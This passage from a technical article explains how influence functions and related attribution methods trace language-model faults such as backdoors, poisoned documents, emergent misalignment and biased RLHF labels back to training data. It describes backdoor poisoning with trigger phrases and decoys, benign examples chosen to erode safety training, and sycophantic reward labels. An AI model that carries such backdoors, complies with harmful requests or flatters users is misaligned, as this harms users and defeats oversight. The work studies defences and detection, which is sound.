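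$H_{\mathrm{pt}}$ and $H_{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the Hessians for the two stages, and $\ell_{\mathrm{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss. The paper's version omits the factor $\alpha$ and uses the opposite sign convention.

The fraction of the original shift that survives fine-tuning in a given direction is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning data in that direction. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$ and $h=0.01$, about 1 percent survives. If the fine-tuning data don't constrain the direction, $h=0$ and the whole shift survives. The formula therefore predicts that a response to a trigger phrase would survive fine-tuning on ordinary questions that never contain the phrase, if the response depends on parameters that those questions don't constrain.

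The developer did not use the penalty, so the auditor cannot look up $\alpha$ in the training log. Its value affects the size of the scores and can affect the ranking. To check whether the closeness assumption is reasonable, the researchers compared two pairs of models before and after fine-tuning. The change in the weights was at most 8 percent of their original size. This is encouraging, but a small change in the weights can still have a large effect on behavior.

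They tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by searching for sentences that state a given fact. With little damping, the method found these sentences more often than keyword search or the ordinary influence function did. With more damping, it did little better than the ordinary influence function or a plain gradient product. They again scored the results by whether the sentences stated the fact, but Chang and colleagues had already found that such sentences are often not the ones that most influence the model's answer.

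In another example, the 3-billion-parameter model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score said that they are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century. The article is relevant but contradicts the answer. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether the article strengthened an association between the cookies and China or had little effect.

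Accurate scores for the last stage of training can still miss the effect of an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC's scores for short stretches of the arithmetic stage had an LDS above 0.99 in both models, but they covered only that stage and so could not measure how much pretraining on code had helped.

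### The largest runs and the largest checks

A method can run on a large model without producing accurate scores. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC's estimates competitive with those of slower iterative methods, but that comparison shows only how well EK-FAC solves the equation behind the scores. It does not test whether the solution predicts the results of retraining.

In the table below, a check means comparing scores with models retrained on altered data. The results are LDS values except for AdamW-influence, whose correlations come from removing one example from one step and replaying the run. A dash means the method's developers reported no such check. Companies may have done larger runs without publishing them.

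| Method | Largest model run | Largest model checked | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 70 billion, fine-tuning data | 124 million | 0.21 to 0.34 |
| LoGra | 70 billion, fine-tuning data | Between 286 million and 1.4 billion, pretraining | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion | About 2 billion, fine-tuning | No better than guessing |
| TrackStar | 8 billion, pretraining | – | – |
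| Gradient product at one checkpoint | 8 billion | 152 million, 100 steps | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Multi-stage influence function | About 3 billion | – | – |
| TRAK | At least 2 billion | About 2 billion, fine-tuning | No better than guessing |
| MAGIC, fine-tuning | About 2 billion | About 2 billion | 0.97 |
| STRIDE | 1.4 billion, pretraining | 1.4 billion | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| AdamW-influence | 1 billion, fine-tuning | 1 billion | 0.28 to 0.67 |
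| MAGIC, 100 steps during pretraining | 152 million | 152 million | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| MAGIC, full pretraining run | 86 million | 86 million | 0.17 to 0.22 |

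## Tracing a behavior to a few training examples

If a few hundred documents caused the nonsense about the kettle, the auditor only needs a method that ranks those documents near the top of the list, not accurate scores for all 40,000 contributors. Such a ranking is also easier to test than an estimate of the size of an effect, because researchers can plant the responsible examples themselves and see whether the method finds them.

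The difficulty depends on what the auditor already knows. The retailer has seen the nonsense and can supply a question that produces it, so the auditor can search backward from that question. Another retailer might have no complaints and ask only whether anyone has tampered with its assistant. Its auditor would have no question to start from and could only look for signs that a few examples have an unusually large influence. Most of the experiments below start from a known fault.

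### A backdoor with decoys

To test the search for a known fault, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions, 500 of them poisoned. The poisoned questions taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Another 500 questions had the same phrase in a different context, followed by the right answer. These were decoys, because a method that only looks for the phrase would flag both groups. After fine-tuning, the attack worked on 80.9 percent of new questions with the phrase in the activating context, and the model still answered about 94 percent of the control questions correctly.

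The researchers combined several attribution methods with four behavior measures: the average loss over the whole reply, the loss on its explanation alone, the logit of the wrong answer, and that logit's margin over the best competing answer. The table shows the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples. A random ranking scored 0.105, because a tenth of the examples were poisoned.

| Method | Loss on reply | Loss on explanation | Answer logit | Answer margin |
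|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gradient product, finished model | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Only TracIn found most of the poisoned examples, and only with a measure that focused on the answer. TracIn probably did better than the gradient product because it uses earlier checkpoints. The finished model had already learned the wrong answers, so the poisoned examples no longer had large gradients.

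Li and colleagues then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained with the same seed. With TracIn and the answer logit, those examples included 84 percent of the poison, and the attack's success rate fell to 5.3 percent. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples lowered it to 5.0 percent, which is close to the model's ordinary error rate. With the answer margin, the removed examples included only 75 percent of the poison, yet the success rate still fell to 5.1 percent. About 125 poisoned examples remained but no longer produced the behavior. An auditor therefore needs to find only enough of the poisoned examples that the rest have no effect. If an attacker had planted several thousand, removing 75 percent might not be enough.

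The lists from TRAK and LESS contained at most 24 percent of the poison, and removing the listed examples mostly left the success rate near 80 percent. The exception was LESS with the loss on the reply. Its list was hardly better than a random one, but after those examples were removed, the success rate averaged 62 percent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The model probably failed to learn the backdoor in one of the three runs. An auditor who had done only that run would have blamed the wrong examples for the backdoor.

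The choice of query mattered as much as the method. When the researchers used questions with the trigger but asked which examples supported the correct answer, TracIn's AUPRC with the answer logit fell to 0.061, below chance. The poisoned examples work against the correct answer, so they presumably ranked near the bottom. Without the trigger in the question, no combination exceeded 0.309. An auditor investigating the kettle fault should use a question that produces nonsense and measure the model's tendency to give that reply.

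The answer logit is also a poor measure for some faults. In a related test, Li and colleagues gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an irrelevant explanation followed by the right answer. Measures based on the answer detected the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94. For the irrelevant explanations, the gradient product scored 0.596 when computed from the loss on the explanation, but only 0.242 when computed from the answer margin. The kettle reply is nonsense throughout, so a loss over the whole reply may suit it better than the logit of one token.

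The results also varied between models. TracIn with the answer logit scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B but only 0.464 on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack had worked less well on Llama, succeeding 49 percent of the time, so there was a weaker effect to trace.

### Comparing activations instead of parameters

Most of the numbers in a full gradient may have little to do with the trigger. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares examples by the model's internal activations. Its method, RepT (for representation gradient tracing), takes two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the reply, which shows how those activations would have to change to make the reply more likely. RepT joins the lists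 and scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its combined list and the query's.

To test RepT, researchers poisoned 5 percent of 5,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. RepT's AUPRC at finding the poisoned examples was 1.000 on all three models, while none of the gradient-based methods exceeded 0.113. RepT was nearly as accurate at finding harmful examples and false facts. On a 7-billion-parameter model with all parameters fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

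The comparison probably makes the gradient methods look worse than they are. They used the loss on the reply, and most of them did badly with that measure in the later test with decoys. The training data also contained no decoys, and decoys can mislead methods based on activations. In the conditional-backdoor test, Li and colleagues found that about a fifth of the 500 examples with the most similar activations were decoys, twice as many as random selection picked.

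RepT should be less vulnerable to decoys than plain similarity because a decoy and a poisoned example train the model to give different replies, so their gradients differ. In a related result that supports this, the same researchers added information about the training answer and the audited answer to activation similarity, which raised its AUPRC for finding wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984. For irrelevant explanations, it rose only to 0.509. RepT uses the gradient at the first token of the reply, so it may do worse on faults that begin halfway through an otherwise normal answer.

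Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure how much less certain the model's prediction would be without a group of examples $S$. They treat the network as linear near its final parameters, which gives each prediction a variance $v$ that depends on the training data $\mathcal D$. The group's score is

$$\mathcal I(S)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{v(\mathcal D\setminus S)}{v(\mathcal D)}$$

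This score can detect redundancy that a sum of individual scores misses. Suppose 50 identical examples are the only ones relevant to a query. Let the variance be 1 without any of them and $1/(1+m)$ with $m$ of them. Removing one example gives a score of $\tfrac12\ln(51/50)\approx0.01$, so the 50 individual scores add up to about 0.5. Removing all 50 gives a score of $\tfrac12\ln 51\approx1.97$, about four times as much.

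Tailor and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the training pictures poisoned. Each of the ten classes had its own trigger and 50 poisoned pictures. For a given query, the method placed all 50 relevant pictures in its top 50. Influence functions with EK-FAC found about 6 percent of them, and TRAK found about 1 percent, no more than random selection. But plain similarity of activations found 98.5 percent, so the method improved little on a much simpler one. Random selection found 1.1 percent, which suggests that each search covered only the roughly 5,000 pictures with the same label as the query. Random selection from all 50,000 pictures would have found about 0.1 percent.

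### One direction for many replies

Sometimes the fault is a general tendency, such as flattering users, and any single reply is a poor query for it. The words of that reply can dominate the scores, so the auditor finds training text with similar wording instead of text that taught the tendency. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the reply with a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can find such a direction by training a simple classifier, or probe, to recognize the tendency from the activations. If $v$ is the direction and $a(x;\theta)$ the activations on a text $x$, the behavior measure is

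$$B(x;\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

and the rest of the influence function stays the same. It took about 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 training examples, nearly the same as an ordinary influence function.

Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods approximate this one. If the auditor ignores both the curvature and how parameter changes carry over from one text to another, the score depends only on how training on an example would move that example's activations along $v$. Projection Difference estimates this movement by comparing the activations on the example's reply with those on the reply the model would have written. It took 142 seconds for the same 1,000 examples. Vector Filter took 57 seconds because it skips the model's own reply and measures the example's activation along $v$. This omission can mislead an auditor, because text that the model would have written anyway may score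 highly even though training on it changes little.

The main test was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on good data mixed with insecure code, bad medical advice, mistaken arithmetic or objectionable opinions. They removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil or sycophantic the replies were. On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence reduced the evil ratings more than the other methods on all four datasets. In many cases, the fast approximations did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

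Half of each dataset was bad examples, so even a random list would have been half right. The test measures how well a method cleans a badly contaminated dataset, which is much easier than finding a few hundred documents in a web corpus. Some bad examples also produced models with worse ratings than others did, so the label "bad" doesn't show how much an example contributed to the harm.

### Harm from examples that look harmless

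A content filter can catch a document that describes a crime, but not ordinary data that happen to weaken a model's safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) describes a 2024 case in which Luxi He and colleagues selected 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. A model fine-tuned on them complied with over 70 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13 percent for a model fine-tuned on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or math questions.

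Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, a faster way to search for such data. It keeps LoRIF's compressed gradients but leaves out the curvature and uses only the network's last four blocks of layers. Leaving out the curvature sharply lowered accuracy in the earlier GPT-2 comparison, where the aim was to predict the results of retraining. Here the researchers only wanted to rank examples for removal, and they argue that gradient similarity is enough for that.

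The first test of SimpleLoRIF used two models with emergent misalignment, one Qwen and one Mistral. It measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples matched the gradients of harmful replies each model had given to questions unrelated to programming. The AUC, the probability that a random insecure example ranks above a random secure one, was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model, compared with 0.5 by chance.

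An AUC of 0.604 is too weak for judging single examples, but it may be enough for judging contributors. If the scores for secure and insecure code follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.604 puts their centers about 0.37 standard deviations apart. An average over 100 examples has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so a contributor who supplied 100 insecure examples would average nearly four standard errors above the center for secure code. This assumes that the examples' errors are independent, which is optimistic for code by the same author. The test also needs harmful replies to search from, so the fault must already be known, even though the data look harmless.

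The researchers then applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Using a model with only 600 million parameters, they computed all the compressed gradients in one hour and one minute on eight high-end GPUs. They removed the 20 percent of examples most similar to a collection of unsafe replies and trained three other models on the rest. They then used an automated attack to try to make those models comply with harmful requests.

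| Model | All data | Gradient filter | Language model as filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The figures are the attack's success rates, averaged over three seeds. The last column is for a filter that removed the same amount of data using a language model's safety rating of each example's text. That filter had almost no effect, which suggests that the harm came from something that isn't visible in the text. The gradient filter largely preserved the models' other abilities, but the attack still succeeded against them 30 to 41 percent of the time.

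The gradient filter's removal rate also varied more by source than the rating model's. The gradient filter removed 7.9 percent of one set of math problems, 17.2 percent of another and 19.4 percent of a third, while the rating model removed between 15.4 and 15.6 percent of each. The removed examples more often contained error messages from failed programs or arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive. Nobody has yet removed just the error messages and retrained the model, so it would be premature to blame the people who supplied them.

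### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

In most of these tests, poisoned examples were far more common than they would be in a pretraining corpus. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of poisoned examples and 0.1 percent of clean ones. If 250 of 5,000 examples are poisoned, it flags 225 of them and about 5 clean ones, so 98 percent of the flagged examples are poisoned. Souly and colleagues used a corpus of 260 billion tokens for their largest model, which is about 260 million documents if a document averages 1,000 tokens. If the same 250 poisoned examples were in a corpus that size, the detector would still flag 225 of them, but it would also flag about 260,000 clean documents, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned.

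In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the examples is poisoned, the detector flags a fraction $t$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the clean ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this hypothetical detector to the share of poisoned or harmful data in each experiment.

| Experiment | Share of examples | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence, SimpleLoRIF on code | 50% | 99.9% |
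| Backdoor with decoys | 10% | 99% |
| RepT | 5% | 98% |
| Information-theoretic method | 1% | 90% |
| 250 documents among 260 million | 0.0001% | 0.09% |

Neither these experiments nor the DATE-LM test, where under 1 percent of the examples were unsafe, come close to the last row. Chang and colleagues searched a much larger collection, but for facts rather than poison. TRAK did far worse in their full search than on a short list of candidates, so good results in small tests may not hold for larger collections.

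A perfect result on a small dataset does not show that a detector will be accurate enough on the large corpus. For half of the documents it flags there to be correct, it could falsely flag no more than about one clean document in a million. A detector that made no mistakes on the 4,750 clean examples in RepT's dataset could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.06 percent, at the 95 percent confidence limit. At that rate it would flag more than 160,000 clean documents in the large corpus. Testing for a rate of one in a million requires millions of clean documents but no retraining, since the auditor only has to score them.

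Grouping the flagged documents by contributor makes the problem much easier. If one contributor supplied all 250 poisoned documents and nothing else, the detector flags 225 of them, or 90 percent. An innocent contributor with 250 documents would have an average of 0.25 flagged. The guilty contributor stands out clearly even though almost all of the flagged documents are false alarms. The auditor should compare each contributor's count with the number expected by chance, rather than only rank contributors by the percentage flagged, because a contributor with a single document could have 100 percent flagged by bad luck.

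This works only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly. They tend to cluster, as they did on the refusals in the DATE-LM test, so an innocent vendor of safety data could have a high count. An attacker could also use 250 accounts with one document each. Each account would then have at most one flagged document, which is not unusual in a corpus with many small contributors, so the counts would not reveal the attacker unless the auditor had linked the accounts.

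A second detector can also shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 260 clean documents would be flagged by both, along with about 200 poisoned ones. Two gradient methods are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, so it would be better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as gradient scores, activation similarity and upload records.

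### When nobody knows what to look for

Without a known fault, the auditor can't compute influence on the faulty reply. One quantity that needs no query is self-influence, the effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{self}}(z)=\nabla\ell(z;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Under this sign convention, a large value means the model would do much worse on the example if it had not trained on it. In the earlier set of nine 1s and one 11, the gradients are 1 and $-9$ and the curvature is 1, so each 1 has a self-influence of 1 and the outlier has 81. An auditor can compute this for every training example and read the ones with the highest values, which are likely to include mislabeled examples and other oddities that the model has memorized.

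But self-influence can miss a group of examples that are consistent with one another. If all ten values had been 11, the mean would be 11, and every gradient and self-influence would be zero. Self-influence can also miss 250 documents that are the only ones containing a trigger phrase. Once the model has learned from them, it predicts their text well and their gradients shrink. Removing one document changes little because the model learns the same thing from the other 249.

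The conditional-backdoor experiment gives some evidence of this weakness. Li and colleagues tested a ranking by gradient length, which is equivalent to ranking by self-influence without the curvature. Its AUPRC for finding the poison was 0.115 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. On the other two models it was 0.118 and 0.130. Including curvature might improve these figures, but they give little reason to rely on self-influence for finding coordinated poison.

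Another approach is to try many ordinary queries and see whether a few training examples account for an unusual share of the influence on any of them. For a query $q$, let $T_k$ be the $k$ examples with the largest absolute scores. Their share of the total is

$$C_k(q)=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_k}|\mathcal I(z_i)|}{\sum_{i=1}^n|\mathcal I(z_i)|}$$

This share also depends on the size of the corpus. Suppose 250 poisoned documents each score 1,000 and every other document scores 1 from noise alone. The poisoned documents account for 98 percent of the total score in a corpus of 5,000 documents, but only 0.1 percent in a corpus of 260 million. Squaring the scores before adding them gives large scores more weight, which raises the poisoned documents' share of the total in the larger corpus to 49 percent.

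It makes sense for a contributor audit to divide each contributor's share of the estimated influence by its share of the data. A contributor whose text has average influence gets a ratio of 1. The contributor with the 250 poisoned documents gets about 1,000 in the large corpus, because noise from other documents no longer obscures its total. The ratio is unstable for contributors with few documents, because one bad score can make it huge.

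A high concentration can have an innocent cause. The answer to a question about an obscure village may depend on one web page, and some examples score highly on almost every query. The auditor therefore needs to compare the concentration with what is normal for similar queries. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) make this comparison in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to strongly influence the targeted query. Their method, FIT, computes influence scores for many queries, flags the queries with an unusual number of highly influential examples, and then removes those examples.

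Hammoudeh and Lowd first had to correct a flaw in the scores. For a classifier, the gradient on an example shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right label. An example that the model predicts with probability 0.999 has a gradient roughly 500 times smaller than one it predicts with probability 0.5, so it looks unimportant even if the model learned a great deal from it. The poisoned examples in a successful attack are often like this. To correct the flaw, they rescaled the gradients so that a low loss no longer lowered an example's score.

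The flaw appeared in a test with a classifier for pictures of frogs and airplanes. Its training data contained 10,000 of these pictures and 150 handwritten zeros, which had the same label as the airplanes. The training zeros should strongly influence how the model classifies new zeros, but the usual methods consistently failed to rank them as influential. Rescaling raised the AUPRC up to 25-fold. In tests with images, speech and text, the best rescaled method often found every poisoned example without flagging any clean ones. FIT also worked against an attacker who designed the poison to evade it.

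An auditor can use FIT without knowing which query is faulty, but the faulty query has to be among those tested. If the second retailer's auditor tries 10,000 common questions and none mentions the discontinued kettle, the scores won't reveal the backdoor. If one does mention it, the auditor will probably notice the nonsense in the reply without any attribution. FIT is therefore more useful for plausible faults that a person reading the replies could easily miss, such as recommending one brand for no good reason.

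Training examples can serve as queries too. This avoids having to guess the trigger, because the poisoned examples themselves contain it. A datamodel makes such a search possible. Let $w_{ij}$ be the coefficient that measures how much including example $i$ changes the model's output on example $j$. If a group of examples teaches the same unusual association, its members support one another's predictions, so the sum

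$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}w_{ij}$$

is large for that group compared with other groups $S$ of the same size. The auditor searches for such groups and reads what they contain. Ten accounts that posted parts of the same poison would appear in one group, even if nothing in the registration records connected them.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) presents a way to search for poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. The paper argues that a trigger, which is a feature of the data that strongly predicts a certain output, is not fundamentally different from a natural feature that does the same. The method's main limitation is therefore that it finds strong features in general, whether or not someone planted them. A group of mutually supporting documents might be an attack or just a collection of recipes with an unusual layout.

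The search also requires training many models. Datamodels for 50,000 pictures took many thousands of training runs, and a corpus of 260 million documents has about 34 quadrillion pairs. The size of the random subsets matters too, as it did for the contributor with 300 documents. For a small fine-tuning dataset, the auditor could treat contributors instead of documents as the units, which would reduce the number of runs and pairs. A group of contributors who strongly support one another could then be an attacker's linked accounts, several newspapers that printed the same agency report, or annotators who followed the same instructions, and the auditor can't tell which from the scores alone.

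## Auditing the people who label preference data

Raters can change a model without writing any of its training text. After fine-tuning, developers often pay them to compare two of the model's replies and choose the better one. The retailer's ledger lists only people who supplied text, so it omits these raters. But each choice is a training example, so the auditor can add up the effects of a rater's choices as they would for any other contributor's data. Suppose the retailer also complains that the assistant now pads every answer, and suspects that some raters simply chose the longer reply.

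### How a choice becomes a reward

The usual procedure for training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt with two replies and marks one as better. The developer collects many such choices and trains a reward model to predict them. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The assistant then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

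Let $r_\psi(x,y)$ be the reward for reply $y$ from a reward model with parameters $\psi$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between two rewards into a probability. If the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, then

$$m=r_\psi(x,y_w)-r_\psi(x,y_l),\qquad P(\text{this choice})=\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \ell=-\ln\sigma(m)$$

With rewards of 3 and 1, the model gives the first reply an 88 percent chance of winning. The loss is 0.13 if the rater chose that reply and 2.13 if the rater chose the other.

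To score a label, the auditor needs a validation set, a collection of comparisons whose labels the auditor trusts. The behavior measure is the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ on that set. Putting the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss into the influence function gives

$$\mathcal I=\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla r_\psi(x,y_w)-\nabla r_\psi(x,y_l)\big]$$

A positive score means that extra weight on the label raises the validation loss, so the label looks harmful. The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the probability the reward model gives to the opposite choice. It is 0.05 when $m=3$ and 0.95 when $m=-3$, so on the same pair, a label that contradicts the reward model has about 20 times the influence of one that agrees with it. This makes wrong labels stand out, unless the reward model has memorized them, but it also makes honest minority opinions stand out.

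The auditor must also decide whether to remove a suspicious label or reverse it. To a first approximation, reversing it has $1/(1-\sigma(m))$ times the effect of removing it, which is a factor of two when the reward model scores both responses equally.

### Finding flipped labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores can find biased labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. For a fifth of the comparisons, they marked the longer reply as the preferred one, which flipped 6.56 percent of all labels. In another 15,000 comparisons, they flipped 4.17 percent of the labels toward the more sycophantic reply, using sycophancy ratings from two language models.

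They trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B, and chose validation sets that would expose the bias. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the shorter reply was preferred, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which the less sycophantic reply was preferred. The table shows the AUC for finding the flipped labels.

| Score | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
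| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the validation set | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Influence also detected more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did at equal false-alarm rates, although its lead over GPT-4o on length was only about 5 percent.

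An AUC of 0.8 is too low to accuse anyone over a single label. At the threshold where the detector caught 80 percent of the labels flipped toward length, it also flagged 34 percent of the other labels. Flipped labels were rare, so only about one in seven flagged labels had been flipped. For sycophancy, only about one in 16 flagged labels had been.

As with the insecure code, averaging over many examples could make each rater's total much more reliable. Min and colleagues flipped labels regardless of who gave them. If one rater gave 200 labels and always chose the longer reply, about a third of those labels would be flips, going by the figures from Min and colleagues, and the same calculation would put the rater's average more than five standard errors too high. The errors may not be independent, though, if the rater saw only one kind of question.

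No published study appears to have added up each rater's influence on a model trained on preference data. The closest is Koh and colleagues' work on the crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI. *Users as Annotators* (2025) scores individual raters, but by how attentive they seem to be. Keeping only the 80 percent of users who scored highest raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version from 63 to 67 percent on one dataset and from 67 to 73 percent on another.

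### Disputed labels in the original data

Min and colleagues also scored the original Anthropic-HH labels. Four people, two of them from the research team, judged the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones, without knowing the original choices. With the validation set for length, they disagreed with 47 of the flagged labels and 13 of the random ones. With the validation set for sycophancy, the counts were 55 and 33.

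The paper calls these examples mislabeled, but the four judges are also raters with their own preferences. They agreed with 38 of the 100 labels the length test flagged and called another 15 ties.

In another test, the researchers reversed the labels scored as most harmful and retrained the reward model. After they reversed 9.84 percent of the labels in the length dataset, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 64.1 percent on comparisons where people had preferred the shorter reply. It fell from 44.9 to 38.1 percent on comparisons where people had preferred the longer reply. Overall accuracy rose only from about 47 to 49 percent because the losses on the second group offset most of the gains on the first.

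The same figures imply that even the reward model trained on the original labels was right only 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. This makes it hard to know how far the length results apply to a good reward model. The corresponding model for sycophancy was right about 68 percent of the time.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, found a smaller benefit. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of summaries. Removing the 10 percent of labels scored as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test comparisons. To save computation, they left out the original texts, so the reward model could judge only the wording of the summaries. Influence functions and a plain gradient product ranked mostly the same labels as worst but hardly any of the same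 labels as best, so a bonus for helpful raters would depend heavily on the method.

### An expert and a non-expert

Min and colleagues then simulated two raters with different priorities. They used HelpSteer2, a public dataset that scores each reply for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with scores given by humans. Alice, the expert, multiplies these scores by 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 and chooses the reply with the higher sum. Bob, the non-expert, uses different weights, for example 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he values complexity and verbosity far more than correctness. Bob labels 8,218 comparisons and Alice labels 432. Across five versions of Bob, the two raters agree on 73 percent of comparisons.

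The researchers corrected Bob's weights in four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Compute each label's influence on the loss for Alice's comparisons.
3. Treat the half of Bob's labels with the higher scores as harmful and the rest as helpful.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves using the four quality scores, and give Bob its weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percent, whereas the two distance-based methods lowered it. About 50 of her comparisons were enough to correct his weights reasonably well. But the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 percent, so a large change in a rater's labels can make little difference to the model trained on them.

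Real raters would be harder to correct because two people may disagree about whether a reply is correct, whereas Alice and Bob accept the same four scores for every reply. Alice also counts as the expert only because earlier work had tuned her weights for a reward-model benchmark. If the researchers had used Bob's labels for validation, the same procedure would presumably have taught Alice to prefer verbose replies.

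### Two groups of raters and two validation sets

In the length experiment, the results depended heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues switched to one in which people had preferred the longer reply, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The training labels were the same, but the flipped ones now tended to rank as the most helpful.

A small example shows why. Suppose ten raters each compare a short reply with a long one ten times, and every reply is correct. Eight raters know kitchen appliances well and always choose the short reply. The other two are beginners and always choose the long one because it explains each step. The reward model has one parameter, $\psi$, which is the reward of a long reply minus that of a short one.

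Since 20 of the 100 labels favor the long reply, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\psi)=0.2$. At that point, the gradient is 0.2 for a label favoring the short reply and −0.8 for one favoring the long reply, and the curvature is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. If every validation label favors the short reply, the validation gradient is also 0.2. A beginner's label then has an influence of

$$-\frac{0.2\times(-0.8)}{0.16}=1.0$$

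and the total for the beginner's ten labels is 10. The other totals follow in the same way.

| Labels in the validation set | Each experienced rater | Each beginner |
|---|---|---|
| All favor the short reply | −2.5 | 10 |
| All favor the long reply | 10 | −40 |
| Half favor each | 3.75 | −15 |
| 80 percent short, 20 percent long | 0 | 0 |

A positive total makes a rater look harmful, so each group appears to damage the reward model when the validation set consists of the other group's preferences. In the first row, a beginner's total is four times an experienced rater's, although both gave ten honest labels. The totals differ because the beginners are outnumbered.

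Mixing the validation labels evenly biases the test by making the majority look harmful, because long replies win more often in the validation set than in the training data. If the mix matches the training data, every score is zero.

The developer therefore has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow before anyone can call a label an error. OpenAI made that choice explicit for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. If the retailer also wants its assistant to follow its own preferences, the beginners' labels are errors. But if it hired raters to represent its customers, the beginners did their job, and removing their labels would make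 the assistant less useful to customers like them.

An auditor can at least report the totals under several validation sets. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took 11 hours, but computing the scores afterwards took only 92 seconds.

An auditor can't tell from the rewards which questions divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored two replies about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they largely agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. The auditor therefore needs the individual votes, which are lost if the developer stores only the majority's choice.

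### Other reasons for unusual labels

Even when everyone accepts the validation set, a high score doesn't show that a rater misreported a preference. The rater may have misunderstood the instructions, received unusually difficult comparisons, or judged similar cases differently on different days.

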